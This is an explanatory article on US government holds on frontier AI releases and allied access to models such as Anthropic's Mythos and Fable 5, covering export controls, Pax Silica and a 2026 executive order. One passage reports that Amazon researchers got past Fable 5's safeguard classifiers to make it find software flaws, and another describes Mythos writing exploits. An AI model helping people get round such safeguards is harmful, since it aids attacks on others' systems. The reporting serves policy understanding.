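# Allied access to American frontier AI models and the effect of US government holds on their release

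## American models and the partnerships built around them, to early 2026

Allied access to American frontier AI models is the ability of governments, companies and researchers in countries friendly to the United States to use the most capable general-purpose AI models. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of these models. Foreign customers seldom hold a copy of a model and instead use it over the internet, on computers that its maker controls. The US government can therefore cut off users abroad by giving an order to an American company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave such an order, barring foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two Anthropic models. Soon afterwards the government had OpenAI restrict its next model to approved customers.

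Both were government holds, meaning government orders or requests that stop, delay or narrow the release of a model. How far they betrayed allies' trust depends on what Washington had told those allies beforehand. Much of what it told them dates from 2025, when the United States dropped a scheme that ranked countries by their access to AI and began to build partnerships instead. The best known is Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that seven governments signed in December 2025.

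### How hosted access works

Training a large language model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough specialised chips can run the model without anyone's permission. The makers of the leading American models keep the weights to themselves and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet.

Suppose a bank in Osaka wants an American model to look for flaws in its software. The bank opens an account with the maker or with a cloud company that resells the model. The seller takes payment details, may check who and where the customer is, and issues a secret key. The bank's program then sends a block of text, with the key attached, to an API (application programming interface), an internet address through which one program can use another. The maker's servers check the key, look up which models the account may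 use, and often screen the text for forbidden purposes. After these checks, chips in a data centre run the text through the model's weights and produce the answer a fragment at a time. The maker may also screen the answer before sending it to the bank.

Someone can cut off or limit access at every link in this chain. The seller can refuse the account or close it. A network operator or the Japanese government can block the traffic, and the maker can reject requests from a given country or from customers who cannot prove their nationality. On the server, the maker can remove the model from the account's list, replace it with a weaker one, or shut it down for everyone. The owner of the data centre can stop the machines. The maker, the largest resellers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and usually the data centre's owner are subject to American law. An order to one of them could therefore affect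 the bank without anyone in Japan taking part in the decision or hearing of it first.

A cloud company can run an American model in a Japanese data centre, which keeps a bank's data in Japan, but the American companies still control the software on those machines and can cut off access. More often, the model runs on servers in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes this as the usual arrangement for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, in which the weights also stay in the United States and foreign users get "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

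Nobody can stockpile a hosted model, because each answer is a new computation on somebody else's machine. A customer can keep the answers it already has, but prepaid credit is only a claim on future computations. A government worried about its supply of chips or gallium, by contrast, can buy ahead. Stockpiled chips go on working after an embargo begins, and a mineral reserve lasts until industry has used it up. A chip embargo also takes effect over years, as hardware ages and competitors upgrade, whereas the loss of a hosted model takes effect at the next request.

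Unlike hosted models, open-weight models are published as files, and people keep the copies they have downloaded. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system built so that no single party controls it. Users can run such a model on their own or rented machines without having to share their data with its developer. The developer loses much of its ability to watch for misuse, which is one reason to keep its strongest models closed. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on what people need in order to use generative AI, counts computing infrastructure to serve the weights among the requirements. A country that switches from hosted access to open weights therefore still depends on chip suppliers, and the United States controls exports of the best chips.

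### Export controls, and why they seemed to stop short of hosted models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of those chips for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed regulations and keeps a list of controlled items. BIS can require a licence, or government permit, before anyone ships a listed item abroad, sends it from one foreign country to another, or hands it over inside a foreign country. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat applications, such as with a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial", so exporters know the likely outcome. A licence exception is a standing permission that removes the need to apply.

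BIS can also restrict exports to a particular company instead of a particular item. Its Entity List names foreign firms and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 82 additions in March 2025 alone. BIS can also tell a single exporter by letter that an item now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without a published rule, and Commerce would use one in June 2026.

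Under BIS's regulation *§ 734.13 Export*, "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the laboratory as if it had sent the code to India. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's guidance page *Deemed exports*.

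Until June 2026, it seemed fairly settled that US export controls did not apply to a person who only typed questions into a hosted model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the software industry relied. They held that using a program in the cloud is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* quotes the test from one of them, that users work with the software "in the cloud, without downloading it", and credits that opinion with the rapid growth of online software. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, because such access does not reveal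 the underlying technology. AI companies took the same view of their products. In *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*, Pham, a user of the API, asked how export law classified it and posted the support desk's reply that customers receive a service and no copy of the model, and that providing a service is not an export.

These advisory opinions gave less assurance than they seemed to. Latham & Watkins stresses that they depended on the facts of particular cases, concerned the duties of cloud providers, and never amounted to a full set of rules for cloud computing. BIS had also begun to qualify them. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued as an update to earlier opinions, warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models might need authorisation where it could serve military intelligence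 or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. Although the statement concerned chips and adversaries, it showed that BIS thought it could regulate some uses of a computer as well as its shipment. In early 2026, a lawyer in Tokyo or London would have had good grounds to think that ordinary use of an American model needed no licence, but would have found no binding commitment that this would last.

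### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The US government had already tried once to sort countries by their access to American AI. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the weight controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. For everything else, the rules depended on where a company was headquartered and where the goods were going. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) sets out three tiers.

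| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, among them Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Almost unrestricted | Generally no restrictions |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and some NATO and EU members | A national quota for 2025 to 2027, with a presumption of denial above it | Tier 1 companies could place their own weights at secured sites; otherwise a presumption of denial |
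| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and Macau | Presumption of denial | No supply |

BIS's licences applied to copies of the weights. A firm in Singapore that sent questions to a hosted model received no copy, so under the reading of the law at the time it needed no licence, whatever its country's tier. The rule would have limited a Tier 2 country's ability to run or build a frontier model itself. Large cloud companies from Tier 1 could put no more than 7 per cent of their controlled computing power in any single Tier 2 country, and American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Data centre firms from Tier 2 could get a separate authorisation, but according to Gibson Dunn, BIS set its limits about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. These terms pushed Tier 2 countries towards using hosted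 models and so depending on the companies that host them.

The officials who wrote the rule presented it as a way to share the most advanced American models with foreign organisations and countries that accepted safety and security conditions. Those conditions were set out in a published regulation, so partners could at least read what they would have to accept.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, ending the offer after four months. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as reasons that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and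 spoke of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world".

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined what Commerce had done. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and remained legally in effect, though nobody enforced it. Commerce argued that its press release merely informed the public about enforcement, but GAO held that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. This technical dispute bears on how much an ally could rely on American policy, because an instruction to staff had changed the terms of access for most of the world and a later instruction could change them back.

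### Exporting the American stack

The administration replaced the tiers with export promotion. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Miller & Chevalier, calls for selling the whole American "stack", from hardware and models to applications and technical standards, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance." An executive order that month set up a Commerce Department programme to promote packages of these goods, including models, from groups of American companies. Such a programme helps sellers find buyers. The action plan requires buyers to be willing to join an alliance, but leaves open what members could expect if Washington later wanted a product back.

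The United States also made bilateral deals. With the United Arab Emirates it formed what The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, calls the AI Acceleration Partnership. It signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. These were political memorandums, mostly about investment, research and shared standards. Such documents could fall far short of a commitment on models. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention AI models or access to them. In it, the two governments express satisfaction with memorandums on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology, agree to deepen their economic cooperation, and welcome the coming declaration.

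### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica the next day, 12 December 2025, at a summit in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the department's senior economic official, led the effort. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the aim was to unite friendly countries in a contest with China over "the supply chains that make AI possible." The Atlantic Council counts eleven signatories at the launch, but the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists seven: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD as guests.

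Two of the six founding partners, Israel and Singapore, had been in the second tier under the diffusion rule, as had most of the countries that joined next. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration in January 2026, India on 20 February, Sweden on 17 March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway on 6 May. Sources differ on when Greece joined. Decode39's *Pax Silica after Finland Italy eyes a place in the new architecture* and Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*, which lists fifteen signatories after Norway's accession, both include Greece by the spring, but the State Department announced its accession only on 23 June. The declaration therefore had fourteen or fifteen signatories at the start of June, depending on whether Greece is counted. A second summit later that month brought in many more, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*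 (2026) puts the total at 25 by August.

The declaration is little more than a page long, and the Japanese and Australian governments have both published it in full. Most of it concerns supply chains, investment and unfair trade, but two passages are relevant to AI models. In the first, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner on strategic stacks of the global technology supply chain", and their examples include "frontier foundation models" along with semiconductors, minerals and energy. In the second, they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering "the full stack" of advances now shaping the AI economy.

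The two passages fall short of a firm promise of access to models. The first is about partnering, which could mean joint research or investment as easily as a right to use a product. The second is about access but does not mention models, so a partner has to read them into "the full stack" from the earlier list. That is a natural reading, and the State Department would have had trouble denying it. The verb "endeavour" is a greater obstacle, because a government that tried for a while and then stopped could still claim to have kept its word. The drafters also did not define "trusted partners", or state that signing makes a government one or that a trusted government stays so. (In 2026 American officials would use the same term for organisations allowed to use a model before the public.) There is no minimum period of access and no duty to give notice before access ends. All the signatories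 undertake the effort together, so on paper Japan owes it to the United States as much as the United States owes it to Japan.

The signatories also acknowledge the importance of helping one another enforce the rules each uses to protect its sensitive technologies and vital infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control." A US official who wanted to close a model to foreigners could cite that sentence, even though it is on the same page as the clause an ally could cite for access.

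The declaration is also not legally binding. It is worded as a political statement, in which the governments affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek, and it has none of the provisions that put a treaty into effect, such as ratification, a date of entry into force or a way to settle disputes. It changed no export regulations. A partner that lost access could complain that an understanding had been broken but had no clause to enforce. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the launch "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation" and saw the vagueness as an opportunity for Australia to help fill in the details.

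Signatories generally did not tell their publics that they had secured access to models. The Australian government introduced the text as an agreement on secure supply chains. *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026), from the Swedish foreign ministry, lists supply chains for emerging technologies, innovation, digital infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technologies. Some analysts read more into the declaration. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), by Konark Bhandari, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, argues that it had always been more about AI than about chips, and that it was the front end of the American drive to sell its AI stack. Bhandari presented the access clause as a complete reversal of the diffusion rule, under which India could buy advanced chips only by licence, and noted that it did not come with a licensing requirement "yet". He was right about the change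 in tone, but the legal change was smaller, amounting to a decision not to enforce the old rule and a promise to try to provide access.

### What partners already feared

The worry that Washington might switch off a service is older than Pax Silica, and in Europe it became associated with a case from 2025. In February of that year President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but the company also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

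It is still disputed who cut the connection and who decided to do so. Either version gives foreign customers reason to worry, because in both an official of an international body in an allied country lost a hosted service after the US government put that person on a sanctions list, without giving any order to the Netherlands or the court. Europeans who wanted European cloud services cited the case for the rest of the year, and in October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product. The case is a limited precedent for AI models because it concerned one person under sanctions and involved email, which has many suppliers. Khan could move to another supplier, whereas a customer who lost the strongest AI model on the market would have to use a weaker one.

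India was uneasy for different reasons: the diffusion rule had made it a second-tier country, and even its home-grown AI ran largely on Nvidia and Google processors. Bhandari expected the government to keep hedging against "any crippling dependence on the United States for critical technologies", regardless of any agreements it had signed. The advice to Washington in March 2026 was to avoid coercion in selling the American stack, or at least to assure partners that technology they adopted would not be "arbitrarily withdrawn".

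## Selected access to Mythos and the voluntary review order, April to early June 2026

Anthropic set the first limits on foreign access to a frontier model in 2026. In early April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, but declined to put it on general sale. Instead, it created Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected institutions use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Over the next two months, US officials became increasingly involved in deciding who else could join. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a similar voluntary arrangement for future models.

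### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's web page *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's skill in cybersecurity to its skill in programming, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. By the launch, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* gives this ability as a reason Anthropic kept the model from the public.

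Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. Only one, JPMorganChase, is a bank. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The partners had only hosted access to the model, through Anthropic's own API or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produced, but set aside up to $100 million in credits for the work.

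The announcement alarmed financial officials. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank heads to an urgent meeting. Banks without the model began pressing for it.

### Early requests from Europe

Britain's was the only foreign government with early access to Mythos. Its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, evaluated the model before the rollout. As late as 1 June, the Financial Times story *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) described the British government as the only party outside the United States known to have access. Germany's federal cybersecurity office was also talking to Anthropic, but The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*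 reported that the office learned how the model worked without getting to test it.

German central bankers were among the first to complain in public. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, argued that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg Law, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Eight days later Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, told the Reuters reporter Becker that the European Commission and national governments should make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States", evidently because he thought the decision lay in Washington.

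*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, thought Anthropic might want the best outside testers and a low risk of leaks. He said the British institute had a record of such testing, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, pointed instead to the US government's role, arguing that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

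### Washington's part in choosing the users

There is good evidence that Washington resisted wider access. In late April Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, and administration officials told the company they disagreed with the plan. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, a Bloomberg report by Lowenkron and Anderson, cites an official who asked for anonymity. It does not give the nationalities of the 70. The White House published no order and, as far as the reporting shows, relied on no legal power. Its objection was still a pre-release hold, meaning a government hold before a model's public release.

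The reason is less certain. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power. A hosted model runs on a limited number of chips, so heavy new users can slow the service for existing ones, who included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Anthropic disputed this. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company spokesperson said that "Compute is not a constraint" and that Anthropic was discussing with the government how to bring in more parties. Schaefer attributes the opposition to security concerns. Anthropic and the administration were also on bad terms because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

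Two allied officials confirmed on the record that the US government was involved. One was Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who said on 29 May that British banks still had no access. Milliken (2026) reported in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* that Bailey believed that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why the process differed between companies.

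Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who met Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, fared better in the same process. She said that day that she had heard of considerable progress on "protocols" between the leading AI companies and the US Treasury, according to *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), published by Japan's Financial Services Agency. Japan's three largest banks also met Bessent, and the American side signalled that it would "positively consider" giving them Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Katayama later disclosed that Bessent had told her access would come within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

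It took three. On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions had access, and thanked the Americans for honouring the commitment between the two finance ministries. In the Financial Services Agency's translation, she also described the deal as one between private parties "at least in principle, even if the government is taking a leading role". Bessent had kept his promise about a company's product roughly on time. Katayama said the promise concerned when access would start, and she mentioned no commitment about how long it would last.

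### The expansion of 2 June

Katayama had agreed to time her announcement with Anthropic's. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. In April, the White House had opposed an expansion less than half that size. Anthropic had worked on the new expansion for several weeks with the US government and others. The new organisations were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start.

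Anthropic did not name them, but the Financial Times, citing an unnamed source, named fifteen countries. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The reported members also included NATO, the Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, and two firms on which international finance depends, the payment messaging network Swift and the settlement company Euroclear. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* adds the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA.

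Pax Silica membership does not explain this list. Nine of the fifteen countries, including Canada, France and Germany, had not signed the declaration by then. Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and several other signatories are missing, although the list was incomplete and some of them may have had a partner whose name did not leak. Katayama's account suggests that Washington also weighed older ties. She said the Americans had to coordinate with defence interests and with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

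Joining the programme also did not always bring immediate access. The reported members included ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered the model after Commission officials visited San Francisco at the end of May. An ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times that "the conditions are still being agreed". Dubois and Murgia report that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model. The EU also had to set up its own safeguards first, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero Hernández points out in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that from 2 August the EU's AI Act would let the Commission demand access to models, which would strengthen its bargaining position. By September ENISA had a later model, Mythos 5, according to MLex's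 *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

Britain's large banks waited longer for access than its government did. In July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, most of them the local operations of American lenders, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website.

### Why defenders wanted the model, and why others wanted few users

If attackers have a model of this class and a bank does not, they can search the bank's systems for weaknesses that its own staff and tools have missed. Theurer complained that German banks understood this threat but, without the model, could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying" or draw up a list of what to fix first.

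Glasswing gave some protection to institutions outside it, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Those updates do not repair code that a bank wrote for itself or bought from a local supplier. Katayama observed that Japanese institutions build their systems in particular ways, with relatively heavy use of machines on their own premises, and an American partner scanning its own code would be unlikely to find flaws in those systems. Bailey added that banks are so interconnected that no country could safely protect only its own, which gives even a purely self-interested American official a reason to want foreign banks to be secure.

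In April, though, no attacker was supposed to have Mythos. Those without access were in danger only if the model leaked or others caught up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, and Katayama thought China could catch up within six months or a year. On those estimates, early access gave a bank a limited head start, which shrank with each month the bank spent waiting for approval.

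The argument for limiting access to a few partners is that a model that can find flaws in its user's code can find them in anyone's. Anthropic conceded in June that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent this misuse, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It therefore had to rely on choosing its users, and every new partner brings staff, accounts and contractors. Katayama expected outside specialists to do much of the practical work for Japanese banks, so approving one institution could lead to several firms using the model.

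Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Anthropic could block such people once it noticed them, but they would still know about any flaws they had already found. The breach is a reason for caution about adding users. It also shows that limiting access to about 50 organisations did not keep others out, which strengthens the case for letting those outside the group prepare.

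Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated. The benefit of adding more users was also limited in practice. The first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and Anthropic's own scan of 1,000 open-source projects flagged 23,019 possible ones. By June the company thought that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. An organisation without the engineers to repair flaws would gain little from finding more of them.

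Anthropic's choice of partners partly met both concerns. It looked for organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This approach protects many people with each added account, but a national bank or water company in a small country would struggle to meet that standard. Neither side's argument justifies treating a well-secured bank in London as a greater risk than one in Ohio. But the reported worry about computing power does disadvantage foreigners, because it put the US government's own use first.

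### The order of 2 June and its May draft

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to warn that voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies in the race with China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump signed a revised version of the order in private on 2 June.

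Much of the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about protecting the US government's own computers. Frontier models come up mainly in section 3, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build two things.

One part of the order is a classified benchmark of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is above a certain threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was dangerous only in another area, such as biology, would fall outside the definition. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers to expect to have to ask the government whether a model is covered,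 because the process is classified.

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 September and asks for an assessment, and the NSA immediately decides that the model is covered. The company may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If the government uses all 30 days, the partners get access in early October. The public gets access later, on a date the order doesn't specify. Durán's article and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* both describe the window as 30 days before public release, which understates how long an ordinary customer might wait.

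The order neither defines "trusted partners" nor sets criteria for choosing them. Rejected applicants cannot appeal, because section 5 rules out any right enforceable against the government. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, acknowledged that joint selection would let officials "pick winners and losers" and could leave those not selected less prepared for attacks. They thought having no order would be worse, because the government would keep getting access through back channels on terms it set case by case. The handling of Mythos that spring fits that description fairly well.

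Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), paraphrases this as a statement about the whole order, but the clause covers only section 3. It prevents officials from citing that section as the legal basis for a licence, but does not stop them from requiring one under another law.

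The abandoned draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is almost identical to the final order, but it would have given the government up to 90 days instead of 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The only other notable change it identifies is the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The draft already contained the secret benchmark, the joint choice of partners and the disclaimer. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight. A foreign bank hoping to be a trusted partner might now get a model up to two months sooner, but its chances of being selected were no clearer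 than before.

Neither version mentions foreign users or allied governments. The order tells agencies to help certain domestic groups get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These groups are public bodies at every level of American government and operators of essential services, including small local banks and rural hospitals. The outside world appears as a source of "external threats" and of theft by adversaries. The fact sheet has the same domestic focus and calls the president's approach "America First".

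The order does not exclude allies. It leaves "trusted partner" undefined, so a Japanese organisation could qualify, and on the day Trump signed it, Anthropic was admitting organisations from more than 15 countries after weeks of work with his officials. But the order does not require anyone to consider an ally's needs, consult its government or warn it of a delay. Nor does it mention Pax Silica, although that declaration's access clause also uses the term "trusted partners". A signatory that wanted a covered model would have to rely on goodwill or on its finance minister getting Bessent's attention.

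Section 5 also preserves every power that existing law gives to a government department. These include the Commerce Department's export controls, which the department used ten days later to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

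## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, 9 June to 1 July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale, so the public could use a Mythos-class model for the first time. An order from the Commerce Department had taken both offline by the night of Friday 12 June, and ordinary customers did not start getting Fable 5 back until 1 July.

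### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic's case for selling Fable 5 rested largely on its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set them to block many harmless requests too, so a trick that got slightly past them would probably still reach only harmless material. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

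The US government knew the release was coming. It had helped test the safeguards, as had Britain's AI Security Institute. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had given officials the date several times without objection. Another person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had also warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order of 2 June. If so, the framework being tested did not exist yet, since agencies still had most of their 60 days to design it.

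Trust was already low, partly because of foreign users. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

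That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify flaws in software. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the issue on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

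Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 pm Eastern time call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

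### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect at once and would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

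Lutnick had included deemed exports, so a French engineer working in Boston needed a licence as much as a bank in Paris did. Blocking connections from abroad, as Anthropic already did for China, would therefore not have been enough. A customer's internet address and payment card indicate roughly where the customer is, but they do not show citizenship. A passport check would not have been enough either, because the rule exempts foreigners who are permanent residents of the United States. Anthropic wrote that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and therefore suspended both models for all users.

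Business customers made the sorting even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build a model into their own software, such as a sales platform or a programming tool, which their foreign employees and contractors may use. Anthropic would receive a request from an American company's account, but the person who typed it might be a contractor in Poland.

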